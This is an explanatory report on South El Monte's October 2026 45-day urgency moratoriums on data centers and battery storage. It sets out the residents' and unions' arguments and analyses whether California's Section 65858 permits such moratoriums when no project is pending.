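# South El Monte's 45-day moratorium on data centers and battery storage facilities

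## The vote of October 6, 2026 and the city behind it

On Tuesday, October 6, 2026, the city council of South El Monte, a small city in Los Angeles County, California, unanimously passed two urgency ordinances. One stopped the development of data centers in the city for 45 days, and the other did the same for battery energy storage systems. A data center is a building full of computer servers, with the power supply, cooling and backup generators they need. A battery energy storage system, or BESS, is a set of large batteries, usually lithium-ion, that stores electricity and releases it later. The council left the decision on whether to ban the two uses permanently to a later meeting.

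An urgency ordinance is a local law that takes effect immediately, without the usual readings and waiting period, and needs a larger majority than other local laws. California cities adopt land-use moratoriums, or temporary stops, under Section 65858 of the state's Government Code. A spokesperson for steel and construction groups told the council that South El Monte's moratorium would violate that section.

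Almost everything on record about the meeting comes from one article on the news site Streetsblog Los Angeles, *South El Monte Puts 45 Day Moratorium on Data Center* (Greenspon, 2026). It is the source for the pair of ordinances, the unanimous votes, the plan to discuss a ban and the absence of any data center project in the city. The ordinances, agenda and staff report do not seem to be online. Greenspon is unlikely to have gotten the outcome of the votes wrong, but how he interpreted the speakers calls for a little more caution because he was not always neutral. He wrote, for example, that one union speaker was "handwaving" residents' concerns.

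### The city

South El Monte lies in the San Gabriel Valley, the built-up basin east of Los Angeles. The city covers 2.85 square miles and had 19,567 residents in the 2020 census, or about 6,900 people per square mile, according to Wikipedia's article *South El Monte, California*. It has little room for a large industrial facility far from homes, which is partly why a battery fire or a row of diesel generators worries people here more than it might in the desert.

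The city has a council-manager government, in which an elected council sets policy and a hired city manager runs the administration. According to LA County's *Roster of City Officials* (2026), the council had five members in July 2026: Mayor Gloria Olmos, Mayor Pro Tem Rudy Bojorquez, Manuel Acosta, Hector Delgado and Larry Rodriguez. If all five attended on October 6, the votes were 5–0.

Industry is important to the city's land use, but a reliable figure for its industrial acreage is hard to find. GatherGov's *Real Estate Developments in South El Monte, CA* (2026), an automated summary of council and planning meetings, reported more than 500,000 square feet of industrial projects in the pipeline as of March 2026, with large warehouse and logistics projects moving from approval to construction. An automated summary is weak evidence for an exact number, but the rough scale is plausible, since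 a single warehouse that the city rejected in 2026 would have covered 221,815 square feet, according to the city's figure in NoticeRegistry's *Notice of Public Hearing*.

Southern California Edison, the main electric utility in this part of the county, upgraded its Mesa substation in nearby Monterey Park within the last few years, roughly doubling its capacity. A substation steps high-voltage power down for local use, and a data center developer needs one with capacity to spare. *Monterey Park Votes To Explore A Permanent Data Center Ban*, an article in the real estate publication Bisnow, credits the upgrade with a big part in drawing data center developers to that city, including the firm behind a project five minutes' drive from the substation. Developers have therefore had a practical reason to look at this part of the valley, but nothing public suggests that any of them looked at South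 El Monte for that reason.

### Data centers and the demand from AI

Data centers predate the current wave of artificial intelligence, and most of what they do is mundane. In an April 2026 report, staff of the San Gabriel Valley Council of Governments (SGVCOG), an association of the valley's cities, listed cloud computing, financial systems, logistics platforms and government operations as uses of data centers alongside AI applications. The report is included in SGVCOG's *Agenda and Notice of the Regular Meeting* (2026).

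Developers now want bigger data centers with much larger electrical connections because training a large AI model and answering the requests of millions of users takes very large numbers of high-power chips running together. The association's staff reported that the California Energy Commission estimated in May 2024 that data centers accounted for about 2% of the state's annual electricity demand and that their consumption might double within ten years. The staff also cited a December 2024 report from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which put the national share at about 4.4% and estimated that it could reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. These estimates are about two years old, which is a long time in this industry. California has also had less of the growth than some other states, although several of its utilities expected data center load to increase substantially within four years.

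The nearest concrete example is the project at 1977 Saturn Street in Monterey Park. It was to be a 247,000-square-foot building with its own substation, 24 diesel backup generators and a peak demand of nearly 50 megawatts, according to Streetsblog Los Angeles' *Monterey Park to Draft Ballot Measure Banning Data Centers* (2026). A megawatt (MW) is a rate of using or supplying electricity. Shaolei Ren, a professor at UC Riverside, said that this much power would supply 40,000 homes. South El Monte has about half that many residents.

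### Battery storage, and how it differs

A battery storage facility stores electricity generated elsewhere. It collects energy from the grid and discharges it later when needed, typically at times of high demand, according to City of Escondido's *Ordinance No. 2024-12R* (2024), an urgency measure against new storage facilities in that city north of San Diego. In California, this often means charging on midday solar power and discharging in the evening.

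Two numbers describe a battery storage facility. Its power, in megawatts (MW), is the rate at which it can deliver electricity. Its energy, in megawatt-hours (MWh), is the total it can deliver before it runs down. A 100 MW system that can run at full power for four hours holds 400 MWh. People often quote only the megawatts, which makes comparisons with data centers misleading. A 50 MW data center may draw close to 50 MW at any hour, while a 50 MW battery can supply that much for a few hours before it has to recharge. Over a full cycle, the battery returns somewhat less energy than it took in.

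Battery storage also takes up little land. In Covina, a developer proposed 110 MW on two sites totaling about 3.4 acres, where two industrial buildings would have been demolished, according to City of Covina's *Notice of Public Hearing* (2026). In Irwindale, the request was for 400 MW on 15.94 acres, including a substation and an overhead power line. The state's record of that project, CEQAnet's *San Gabriel Battery Energy Storage System (BESS)* (2025), is a notice of determination, which an agency files after it has reviewed a project's environmental effects under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) and approved it. The Covina proposal works out to about 32 MW per acre and the Irwindale project to about 25. Storage developers can therefore use ordinary industrial lots, which makes a city full of them a natural place to look for sites.

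The main fear about battery storage is fire, while complaints about data centers include electricity bills, water, noise and generator exhaust.

South El Monte dealt with data centers and batteries on one night partly because the two are related. Data centers add load to the grid, and batteries are one way to cover the hours when that load and everyone else's peak together. A data center can also keep batteries on site as backup in place of diesel generators. SB 978, a bill before the state legislature in April 2026, would have limited backup power at facilities drawing at least 75 MW to on-site solar panels, wind turbines and batteries. In February 2026 the City of Industry, another city in the valley, approved battery storage on the site of a shopping mall, and SGVCOG staff noted that data centers might use the storage.

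Local politics also contributed to the vote. LAist reported that groups such as No Data Centers San Gabriel Valley have organized against data centers and against battery storage as infrastructure that supports them. In June 2026, Covina's planning commission voted down a storage system, evidently the 110 MW project, after hearing from the public.

The connection between data centers and batteries is limited, though. A grid battery does the same job whether evening demand comes from servers or air conditioners, so a council could reasonably want battery storage but not data centers, or the reverse. Two separate ordinances suit that situation better than one, because the council can extend, amend or drop the moratorium on batteries without changing the one on data centers.

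### What the ordinances cover

Many offices have a server room, and some houses have a battery on the garage wall. The council probably didn't mean to stop either, but without the text of the ordinances, nobody can check whether they exempt such uses or how they define data centers and battery storage facilities. Nor can anyone check the council's findings about the danger to the public or any instructions it gave to city staff. The findings matter most because a city must find a current and immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare before it can use Section 65858.

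Other cities' measures show how such a moratorium can be worded. Nearby Irwindale's hearing notice for its own data center moratorium, archived by NoticeRegistry, covered data processing centers, server farms and "similar facilities characterized by the operation of computer servers", together with related network and storage equipment. That wording covers a building rented out rack by rack, but presumably not an accounting firm with a server closet. Irwindale also gave a reason for its moratorium that may well apply elsewhere. Its zoning code did not mention data centers, so the city had no rules written for them. Escondido limited its 2024 measure to new "commercial" battery systems, which would exclude a homeowner's battery.

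State legislators have preferred to regulate data centers by size, but they have not agreed on a threshold. In the versions that SGVCOG staff summarized in April 2026, SB 1168 would have put a surcharge on data centers with a capacity of 20 MW or more, while SB 887 defined a data center as a commercial facility with a peak demand of at least 50 MW. A 50 MW threshold might have missed the project that set off the fight in Monterey Park, which was "nearly 50" MW. A small city that copied its definition from a state bill could adopt a moratorium that excludes most of what its residents fear.

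### No project, but a vacant site

Greenspon reports that no data center was in development in South El Monte when the council voted, and much of the legal argument depends on this fact. No outlet seems to have reported a battery storage proposal in the city.

The residents were mainly concerned about the land at 825 Lexington-Gallatin Road, where the city had recently rejected a warehouse. The developer, Magellan Value Partners, still owned the land in October, and some residents wondered what it would propose next.

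The site is big enough to justify the question. It covers 21 acres, a little over 1% of the city's land. The warehouse would have stood on a 10.5-acre lot within it, and at 221,815 square feet it would have been only about a tenth smaller than the data center planned for Monterey Park. At the densities of the Covina and Irwindale projects, the same lot could hold roughly 260 to 340 MW of batteries. Either use could have fit on the lot, but there is no public sign that Magellan had either in mind. A data center would also have needed a large grid connection, and it is unknown whether one was available there.

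### After the 45 days

Counting from October 6, the 45 days ended on November 20, 2026. By then the council could have extended one or both moratoriums, or replaced them with a ban. If it did nothing, they lapsed. As of early December, no news outlet appears to have reported which of these happened, and no city document showing the outcome seems to be online. Greenspon reported that the council would consider a total ban at a future meeting, but no account of such a meeting has appeared.

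Other California cities also adopted or extended data center moratoriums that autumn. In early October, Lake Elsinore, in Riverside County, voted unanimously to extend its urgency moratorium by 10 months and 15 days, for a total of one year (Ramirez, 2026, *Lake Elsinore Extends Data Center Moratorium To 1 Year*). San Francisco's supervisors voted in November to extend theirs by ten months (Newman, 2026, *S.F. supervisors vote to extend pause on data centers for 10 months*). San Diego's council unanimously adopted a 45-day moratorium on October 27, a few weeks after South El Monte, after a developer raised the idea of a data center near Old Town (KESQ, 2026, *San Diego City Council unanimously passes moratorium on data centers*).

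An extension on Lake Elsinore's terms would keep South El Monte's moratoriums in force until early October 2027. This is probably the most likely outcome, because the council was unanimous and residents were asking for more than a pause. But this is a guess based on what other cities did, and a lapse would have received just as little news coverage.

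## What each side asked the council to do

Residents who spoke on October 6 asked for a permanent citywide ban on data centers and battery storage, rather than just a 45-day moratorium. They also wanted no new warehouses. The critics wanted no moratorium at all, though they gave quite different reasons.

Greenspon quotes most speakers only briefly, so some of their arguments are hard to judge. Neighboring Monterey Park had a longer version of the same debate on April 20, 2026, at a public hearing on three ordinances to ban data centers, where each speaker had up to five minutes. The automatic transcript, Monterey Park City Council's *MPK City Council Meeting* (2026), garbles some names but is otherwise easy to follow. Two of the union members who spoke in South El Monte, Jason Baez and Cesar Lamas, had also testified in Monterey Park. The situation there was different because a developer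 had applied to build a data center and had only recently withdrawn, but most of the arguments don't depend on that.

### The residents' case for a total ban

Amy Smith said that community organizers had the Lexington-Gallatin land in mind and wanted the city to act before a developer did. She said that data centers and battery facilities harm air, water and electricity, along with "our health, our safety, and our peace of mind". She called the danger "no longer hypothetical" and cited the recent battery fire in La Verne, a city farther east in the county, which led to evacuations and kept some schoolchildren indoors.

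Moving early has a practical advantage, because a ban is likely to start a fight once a developer has spent money on a site. Streetsblog Los Angeles reported that attorney James Pugh threatened Monterey Park with legal action when its council moved toward a ban in February 2026. South El Monte had no data center developer who might fight a ban. Madeline Ocampo, a utilities engineer who testified in Monterey Park, wanted that city's council to "act now before one is proposed here" on battery storage, which its draft ordinances did not cover.

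Ocampo also gave the fullest list of harms. She said data centers need industrial cooling that runs day and night, so the noise never stops. One facility can use millions of gallons of water a year in a drought-prone region. It strains the electrical grid and raises costs for everyone else, and its diesel backup generators pollute the air. She said the city gets almost no local jobs, no foot traffic and no sales tax. She thought battery storage had many of the same problems, as well as "serious and poorly understood fire risks".

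Hirag Balian, another Monterey Park resident, used a comparison to cars to try to explain why a city should ban data centers rather than regulate them. Most cars can exceed a city's speed limits of 25 to 40 miles per hour, but they can also obey them. He asked the council to imagine a car whose lowest speed is 80. The city would have to keep that car off its streets because no speed limit could make it safe. Balian said very large data centers are like that car because they can't run quietly or cleanly: "There is no slow mode." If he is right, no permit conditions from a planning commission would solve the problem. His argument was about "hyperscale" data centers, the industry's word for the largest ones, so it gives little reason to ban small ones.

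Another resident, who gave her name as Catherine, worried that the city could be left with a large specialized building and nobody to fill it. She said the Monterey Park project had no committed user, and she expected the data center boom to end. She had also attended the developer's information session and found much of it "theoretical", especially about what would happen if the generators had to run through a long power failure.

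Another reason residents preferred a ban to a pause was that a council can change its mind. Dave Jones reminded Monterey Park's council that it had voted for a data center before it voted against one, and could vote for one again. He wanted the council to pass the ban that night and voters to confirm it in June. Timothy Hou, the city's community development director, reported that council members had a similar worry. Monterey Park already had a moratorium that would last until January 2027, but in March the council had expressed concern that it was not a complete prohibition. Some residents had seen a moratorium as only a first step from the start. In January, one wrote to the council that it could have its moratorium to study the effects but should also hold a vote (City of Monterey Park, *Agenda Item No 5A Written Communications*, 2026).

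Monterey Park banned buildings that process data for outside customers but allowed server rooms that serve only the main business on the same site, such as an office or a school. As far as Greenspon reported, South El Monte's residents did not go into such detail.

About a dozen speakers in Monterey Park asked the council to study or prohibit battery storage, usually because of fire, even though it was not on the agenda. Caleb, a father of three who lived about 500 feet from the proposed data center, feared "uncontrollable chemical fires" that would undo what residents had achieved. Joyce Vega mentioned the wildfire in Altadena, in the San Gabriel Valley foothills. Neither said a battery facility was imminent.

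Some speakers treated a ban as an issue for the whole valley. A Pasadena resident told Monterey Park's council that its vote would make it easier for other cities to do the same. Hosung Mary cited a University of Cambridge study that, by her account, found warmer ground up to 6.2 miles from data centers. She then listed cities within that distance of Monterey Park, including South El Monte. By her reasoning, a city that bans data centers could still be affected by those its neighbors allow.

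### No new warehouses

Araceli Del Campo Lopez spoke to the South El Monte council about warehouses and climate change. "I've been unemployed for six years as a single mom," she said. She had held a license to operate cranes, a trade involved in building large industrial projects, but found the work hard to combine with raising a baby and went back to school to finish her degrees. She needed a job, but she was more worried about how warehouse development affects the climate, and there were jobs she would not take. She warned of a coming El Niño, the Pacific warming that often brings heavy rain to Southern California, and pointed to flooding in other states.

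Residents had campaigned against the Lexington-Gallatin warehouse for months before the council rejected it. Their petition, *Stop the Harmful Lexington-Gallatin Warehouse Project*, cited the project's environmental impact report, which projected emissions of 7,928 metric tons even after measures to reduce them, above the threshold of 3,000. The petitioners also objected to diesel trucks on residential streets at all hours and to a higher risk of flooding. They said people on four nearby streets had not received proper notice or a real chance to speak.

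At a council meeting on July 21, 2026, Greg Viegas and Peter Gonzalez also suggested using the land for housing or a sports complex, and Balam Corzantez suggested local businesses, perhaps with a night market, according to GatherGov's *South El Monte, California Development News* (2026). Gonzalez said that warehouse jobs were temporary and that young people needed careers with better prospects. The GatherGov page is another automated summary, and one of its headlines calls the city "South Almani", so the speakers' names may also be wrong.

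The demand for no new warehouses shows that many residents objected to more heavy industry next to their homes, whatever the buildings contained. The demand also went beyond the two urgency ordinances, and nothing in Greenspon's article suggests that the council considered a moratorium on warehouses.

### The legal objection and the case for ordinary review

Cherie Cabral, who spoke for the Western Steel Council and the California Construction Labor Management Trust, argued that the moratorium would be illegal because there was no current and immediate threat, which Section 65858 requires.

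Greenspon quotes her as saying, "Data centers can create a constant hum that could be audible." She opposed the moratorium, so she was most likely reading out one of the city's own findings to show how weak it was, especially since she immediately said it contradicted the statute. If so, her argument is reasonable. An urgency ordinance takes away the time people normally have to study a proposed law and object to it. A city should have to show a real emergency first, and a possible hum from a building nobody has proposed is hardly an emergency.

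Smith and Cabral were partly arguing about different things. Smith cited a battery fire as evidence of a present danger, while Cabral's example of a weak finding was about data centers. Smith could be right about the battery storage ordinance and Cabral about the data center one.

Frankie Jimenez, of Iron Workers Local 416, took a more moderate position. "Data centers should be subject to a reasonable review process as well," he told the council, and he accepted that the city might need more standards and safeguards. He wanted the city to write them through ordinary planning review. In that process, a developer applies for a permit, staff study the project and its environmental effects, the public comments at a hearing, and the city approves the project with conditions or turns it down. Jimenez said other kinds of development go through this review, and he saw no reason to treat data centers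 differently.

Ralph Velador made the same case at greater length in Monterey Park, on behalf of the Southern California District Council of Laborers. He described the steps a project goes through, including early meetings on what a study should cover, review under CEQA, and the planning process. He said a city keeps control throughout. "You can kill a project at any moment," he said. He added that a city can also tell a developer to change the project, and that unions and cities had worked that way before. He argued that a ban gives up this flexibility. "Not every data center is a behemoth project," he said, and a rule written with the largest ones in mind would prohibit the small ones too.

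David Moore, a member of the Laborers' International Union of North America (LIUNA), said it was unfair to reject projects "before they are even proposed". Larry Bustos, also a laborer, suggested that Monterey Park write regulations with strong requirements to hire local workers. Neither asked the city to approve a particular building. The residents thought the best time to act was before anything had been proposed.

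Jimenez also argued that skilled workers in the region need jobs close to home so they can be present for their families. He said that if cities in the area refuse these projects, demand for data centers will continue, but developers will build them farther away and ironworkers will have a longer drive.

### Work and wages

Cesar Lamas, a laborer from Pico Rivera, spoke about jobs rather than harms. "I got to put food on the table somehow," he said in South El Monte. He said he wanted to reach retirement and find more work for his fellow union members. He had earlier said in Monterey Park that losing a project cuts the hours of work that support members' pensions and health care.

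At the Monterey Park hearing, Jose Radillo rejected the common objection that construction jobs are temporary. Each project ends, but a construction worker's career consists of one project after another, and he said this work had allowed him and his colleagues to provide for their families. Bustos added that large projects open places in apprenticeship programs, especially for veterans and young people who aren't going to college. Gonzalez similarly asked for careers for South El Monte's young people, although he probably had other kinds of work in mind.

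Jason Baez, also of LIUNA, was the most dismissive of the residents' fears. He gestured at the council members' water bottles and said that people now consider almost everything they touch harmful in some way. He had a serious point, because every land use carries some risk, so the existence of a risk can't be enough to justify a ban. South El Monte has a lot of industry and already accepts a good deal of risk. Baez also said the developers wanted to use union labor, which "provides a living wage".

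Baez gave a warmer and more detailed speech in Monterey Park. He said that more than 24,000 LIUNA members live in Los Angeles County. He described people who come to the union when they are close to homelessness or about to move to San Bernardino because they can't afford to stay, and said the union takes them regardless of their language or past mistakes. He also expected a data center to pay property, utility, business and sales taxes, whereas Ocampo expected no sales tax. Baez said there was plenty of water, but a later speaker responded that Monterey Park residents could water their yards only on Mondays and Thursdays.

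He also questioned whether the opponents represented anyone but themselves. About 100 people had come to oppose data centers, equal to 0.17% of the city's population of 60,000, and he took everyone else's absence to mean they had no problem with the idea. A resident named Teresa replied that people stay home because they are helping with homework, working a second job or too old to drive at night, and that earlier meetings had overflowed into the lobby. She had already asked everyone who lived in Monterey Park to stand up.

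This exchange reflects a disagreement about whose interests a city council should serve. Construction workers live all over the region. Lamas came from Pico Rivera and Jimenez from Norwalk, and both had a stake in whether the area keeps building. But the people who live next to a facility have to put up with it for decades. Better data on noise or tax revenue would not settle how much weight the council should give each group.

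### Union members who sided with residents

Labor was divided. Several South El Monte residents who said they belonged to unions told the council that nobody should make a living from a project the community opposed. Greenspon does not name their unions.

The Monterey Park transcript includes more comments from this side. Vicente Ocampo said he felt conflicted because he was a union member. He told the laborers that bomb makers have jobs too but aren't there when the bomb goes off, and that the builders of a data center would move on while the residents stayed. "Your work is welcomed, but what you want to build is not," he said, and he suggested a Trader Joe's or a daycare. Angelica, a member of the Service Employees International Union who had come straight from a 12-hour shift, wondered how union members could talk about quality of life while putting it at risk in her neighborhood.

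Steven Kung, a member of the Directors Guild and the Writers Guild, criticized the building trades most sharply. He said unions use their power to negotiate with an employer, but here there was no employer, so they were lobbying for technology companies. He called "banning data centers or being pro-union" a false choice. He also thought the trades were neglecting better work. He said only a handful of union members had turned up to support an extension of Los Angeles's K Line rail route, which he said was worth $9 billion in union wages.

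Most of those who named their unions came from film, teaching and services, where nobody loses work if a data center is canceled. Unlike Lamas, Kung could oppose one without putting work at risk. This makes Del Campo Lopez, the former crane operator, a more striking witness than Kung, though it doesn't make Kung wrong.

### What the council chose

After hearing all this, the council unanimously adopted the moratorium. Greenspon reports no explanation from any member, so readers can only infer their reasons.

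The most obvious reason for a moratorium is that it gives the city time to decide what it wants, by keeping out applications without committing the council to anything. With no project pending, it also harms hardly anyone. Cabral relied on that same lack of a pending project, which makes the moratorium harder to call urgent.

Monterey Park had also started with a moratorium. Its council adopted an interim urgency ordinance on January 21, 2026, so it could review its policy. Two weeks later it chose to pursue a ballot measure instead, because it thought a ban approved by voters would last longer. The council adopted its own citywide ban on April 20, 89 days after the first moratorium, even though the city had been considering data center rules since 2024. If South El Monte wanted a carefully written ban, 45 days was probably too short.

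On the night Monterey Park's council banned data centers, it only asked staff to research battery storage. Council member Vinh Ngo warned that some state laws override local rules on storage. His colleague Thomas Wong, who had worked on climate and environmental policy for about 15 years, said he understood the broad need for storage and wanted to balance it against local concerns. South El Monte's council went further and stopped both uses at once. The La Verne fire, which happened between the two votes, may well explain the difference.

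Political pressure may also have influenced the council. At the July 21 meeting, Viegas warned of a possible recall if the council went ahead with the warehouse, according to GatherGov. After that dispute, the council had good reason to act before another one began.

### The points in dispute

Five questions separate the residents from the critics:

1. Can a California city lawfully declare a current and immediate threat when nobody has applied to build anything? If it can't, Cabral wins on the moratorium even if every fear about data centers is justified, and the council would have to make its rules the slow way.
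2. How dangerous is battery storage to the people who live near it? Smith's claim of urgency depends mainly on the answer.
3. Would a data center leave a small city better or worse off, once it has counted the jobs and taxes along with the power, water, noise and exhaust? Baez and Madeline Ocampo could not agree even on whether there would be sales tax.
4. Does ordinary planning review protect residents well enough? Jimenez and Velador trusted it. The warehouse petitioners complained that it had failed to notify them, and yet the council ended up rejecting the project.
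5. Would a city ban achieve what residents want? Jimenez expected developers to build elsewhere, which could mean a distant desert or the next city over, and Ngo's warning about state law raises the possibility that a ban on batteries would not hold.

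## Whether California law allows an urgency moratorium with no project pending

California law probably doesn't allow an urgency moratorium when no project is pending. In 2019 an appeals court struck down a moratorium in another small Los Angeles County city because nobody had done more than ask about opening the kind of facility the city wanted to stop. In South El Monte, nobody is known to have even asked. The city has a decent defense for its battery storage ordinance and a weaker one for its data center ordinance, but Cabral would probably win in court against either.

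Her objection applies only to the temporary measures. Even if she won, the council would not need to find an emergency to ban data centers permanently.

### What Section 65858 requires

FindLaw publishes the text of Section 65858 as it stood on January 1, 2026. The section applies to county boards as well as city councils, and the relevant parts are worded almost exactly as they were in 1999.

A city must be studying a new plan or zoning rule, or intend to study one within a reasonable time, and it can stop only uses that may conflict with it. Most cities would meet this condition, and South El Monte almost certainly did, because its council planned to discuss a total ban at a later meeting.

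Four-fifths of the council must vote in favor, which means four votes on a five-member council. South El Monte's votes were unanimous, so they met this requirement too.

The council must also make two findings in the ordinance: that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a threat that is current and immediate, and that approving more permits for the use "would result in that threat". The threat has to come from permits that the city would otherwise approve, so a danger that already exists somewhere else isn't enough.

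Ten days before the 45-day moratorium expires, the council must issue a written report on what it has done about the problem. This requirement can be easy to meet. The City of Escondido's *10-Day Report Regarding Measures Taken to Alleviate Conditions* (2024) is two pages long. Staff had taken "preliminary steps" to study battery hazards, found one California city with its own storage rules, read a federal report on zoning for energy storage, and talked to interested parties. They had not finished their research, so they recommended an extension.

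A council can extend a moratorium after publishing notice and holding a public hearing, again by a four-fifths vote. If it adopted the moratorium without a noticed hearing, it can add 10 months and 15 days, and later one more year. If it gave notice and held a hearing before the first vote, it can add 22 months and 15 days in a single extension. Either way, the moratorium can last up to two years in total. Greenspon describes public comment on October 6 but doesn't mention a formal hearing with published notice, so it's unclear whether South El Monte could have used the single extension.

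### The timetable from October 6

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Adoption | October 6, 2026 |
| Written report due | November 10, 2026 |
| Expiry without an extension | November 20, 2026 |
| Expiry after an extension of 10 months and 15 days | October 5, 2027 |
| Latest possible expiry, by either route | October 5, 2028 |

The last two dates are right only if an extension begins when the previous period ends. Escondido counted from the day of the vote instead and lost three days.

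City staff have much less than 45 days to work, because a city must publish notice of the extension hearing at least ten days ahead. In June 2026 officials in Coachella, a desert city east of Los Angeles, proposed a data center moratorium. In *Urgency Ordinance Establishing a Temporary (45-Day) Moratorium on Data Center Development*, Bogard and Guiboa (2026) calculated that if the council adopted it on June 4, the notice was due by June 28, and the hearing and report by July 8. That would have given staff 24 days before they had to announce that they wanted more time. South El Monte's council met on Tuesdays in July and October. If it kept to that day, its last chance to extend was November 17, with notice due by November 7.

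If a city lets a moratorium expire, the council can adopt another one only in response to a different event or set of circumstances. A data center application would probably count, and another fire nearby might, but the concerns the council already had in October would not.

Escondido seems to have let its battery moratorium expire before extending it. By the city's own count, the moratorium was due to expire on October 5, 2025, but the council didn't pass the next extension until October 15. City of Escondido's *Ordinance No. 2025-06R* (2025) doesn't explain the gap. An opponent could have argued that the moratorium had already expired and could no longer be extended.

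### The Huntington Park decision

Cabral paraphrased the statute fairly. The court decision that helps her most is *California Charter Schools Association v. City of Huntington Park* (2019), in which the California Court of Appeal ruled on a moratorium on new charter schools. She didn't mention it in the remarks Greenspon quotes.

Huntington Park is about as big as South El Monte, at 3.1 square miles, but it had roughly 59,000 residents and 20 schools. Three of the schools stood within a block of each other, and traffic at drop-off was bad enough that the police and the schools had formed a task force. In September 2016 the city council stopped new charter schools for 45 days, and in October it extended the moratorium by 10 months and 15 days. The council based its findings partly on "numerous inquiries and requests" from people who wanted to open schools, and partly on the lack of charter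 school standards in the city's code. Nobody had applied for a permit, but when someone asked how many applications there were, the city planner reported at least five inquiries in a year and "several serious sit down discussions".

The trial court sided with the city, but the appeals court reversed. The judges held that "mere inquiries, requests, and meetings" are not a current and immediate threat. They reasoned that even an application would not have been one, because a charter school needed a conditional use permit, which a city can refuse or attach conditions to. The owner has no firm right to go ahead until the city grants the permit and the owner acts on it.

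### Stopping applications, and stopping approvals

The judges took much of that reasoning from an older case about San Juan Capistrano, in Orange County. In 1997 a developer applied to build 356 homes at Whispering Hills, and the neighbors objected. The next year the city council told its planners to suspend formal processing of applications on certain large vacant lots while the city reviewed its 1974 general plan. The council exempted so many kinds of project that, according to the developer, Whispering Hills was the only active project still affected.

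In *Building Industry Legal Defense Foundation v. Superior Court*, Sills (1999) gave two reasons why section 65858 does not let a city stop processing applications. The section allows a city to prohibit "uses" of land, and processing paperwork is not a use of land. Processing also cannot create an immediate threat, because filing an application "merely starts the wheels rolling" and the city can still reject it. In his reading, the legislature had deliberately limited moratoriums to "situations where an approval of an entitlement of use was imminent", an entitlement being a permission such as a building permit.

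The court invalidated the ordinance only as far as it stopped the processing of applications. Several recent data center moratoriums also stop processing. City of Monterey Park's *Moratorium Prohibiting Pending and New Data Centers* (2026) bars the city from processing pending applications or accepting new ones. Coachella's officials recommended a stop to "acceptance, processing, and approval". If South El Monte used similar wording, that part of its ordinances would be vulnerable even if an approval were imminent. A developer who won on this point would get an application studied but would still need approval to build.

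Local governments have won in court when a project was close to final approval. Sutter County, which had 65,000 residents, acted when a plan for a new community of 140,000 people was about to become binding before residents could vote on it. Redding acted when a permit would otherwise have been issued within 30 days. In a letter to every city and county in the state, the California Attorney General (2023) summarized these cases and warned that local governments must "show an actual imminent threat" and make specific findings to support it. He read the statute the same way Sills did, though his letter was about housing and doesn't bind courts.

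### A data center moratorium that failed in court

A judge applied these cases to data centers about six weeks before South El Monte's vote. The dispute was in Imperial County, a farming region on the Mexican border, where Sebastian Rucci wanted to build a data center of nearly a million square feet. It would be the largest in the state, according to Brennan (2026) in *Locals are challenging a million-square-foot data center*. The county's supervisors voted unanimously on June 16 to stop all data center projects, according to Suzuki (2026) in *After months of public pressure, Imperial County passes temporary moratorium*. Rucci sued, arguing that there was no true emergency. In July the supervisors extended the moratorium anyway.

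Unlike South El Monte, Imperial County had several data center applications pending. Its zoning allowed data centers by right, so staff had to approve any project that met the standards, without a vote by elected officials. Judge Jeffrey Jones accepted that approval was imminent, but the county still lost the case.

Imperial County's original ordinance said only that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with rules the county was still considering. Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026) points out that the statute requires a finding that approval *would* result in a threat to health, safety or welfare, and concludes that a conflict with rules that don't exist yet is not by itself such a threat. The supervisors corrected the verb when they extended the moratorium, but they still referred only to "concerns regarding adverse effects" and "potential harms",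 without specifying the harm.

This is a trial court ruling, headed "tentative", so no other court has to follow it. But on August 31 Imperial County (2026) announced that it was preparing a new moratorium to address the problems the judge had identified. The ruling also didn't give Rucci permission to build. Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that the project still has to go through environmental review.

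Under this decision and the older cases, a city can adopt an urgency moratorium only if an approval is imminent and the city can identify a specific harm. No approval was imminent for either use in South El Monte. The findings that would show whether the city identified a harm are not public.

### The city's best defense

South El Monte's lawyers would probably argue first for judicial deference. If a council writes down facts that could reasonably amount to an urgency, a judge doesn't investigate whether those facts are true. Jones wrote that he would not have reweighed Imperial County's facts if the supervisors had explained how the permits would endanger people. The council would therefore have to describe the danger in the ordinance, but not prove that a battery facility in South El Monte would catch fire. It could point to the La Verne fire, which was only weeks old at the time.

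They could also argue from the text of Section 65858, which doesn't mention applications. It requires a finding that approving permits would result in a threat, and this can be true of a permit that nobody has requested yet.

There is also a practical argument for acting before anyone applies. In a 1925 case that Sills discusses, the California Supreme Court let a city revoke a permit for a four-unit building while it prepared a zoning plan. The justices were concerned that owners would otherwise build first and defeat the plan. If a city's zoning allows data centers by right, a council that waits for an application may not have time to react. This could distinguish South El Monte from Huntington Park, where the city could always have turned a school down. But it isn't clear how South El Monte's zoning code treats data centers or battery storage, so this argument may not be available.

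These are good reasons for the legislature to loosen the rule, but they are unlikely to persuade a trial judge. California trial courts must follow published Court of Appeal decisions unless those decisions conflict, and no later decision seems to have gone the other way. Deference doesn't help much either, because judges decide for themselves whether the stated facts amount to an urgency. Huntington Park had at least five inquiries, while South El Monte had a vacant site whose owner had wanted to build a warehouse.

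Other cities have taken the same risk. KESQ reported that San Diego's council acted after hearing of a developer's idea. Desert Hot Springs had received no applications when its council voted in July 2026 to extend its moratorium to the full two years. According to The Riverside Record, Mayor Scott Matas told his colleagues that he didn't think the situation called for an urgency ordinance and that acting before studying the effects was "a little backwards", but the vote was unanimous. These votes are better evidence of the politics than of the law, because a city with no project pending has no frustrated developer to sue it.

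Such a city can still be sued. A charter school association brought the Huntington Park case, and the legal arm of a builders' association led the challenge in the San Juan Capistrano case. Sills noted that the builders could sue because the case concerned a public duty. Cabral's organizations might be able to sue on the same ground, although no lawsuit over South El Monte's ordinances seems to have been reported.

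### Why the battery ordinance is easier to defend

Each of the two ordinances needs its own findings, and a judge could strike down one and leave the other in force. A battery fire is weak support for a moratorium on data centers, except perhaps those with large battery rooms.

In its findings, Escondido could cite a specific danger from batteries, a recent example of it in the city, and an actual application. A company had applied in February 2024 to build a 50 MW storage facility with 31 battery enclosures, less than 700 feet from homes. In September, a fire at a different battery facility in the city led officials to evacuate about a square mile for roughly 48 hours, and some schools closed. The council adopted its moratorium the next month. Even these findings might not have been enough under Sills's reading, because an application that a city is still studying is not an imminent approval.

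South El Monte could describe the danger in similar terms by citing the La Verne fire, but it had no pending application, or other evidence that it might soon approve a facility. The fire is evidence of what could happen after a city approves a battery facility. It doesn't make South El Monte any more likely to approve one soon.

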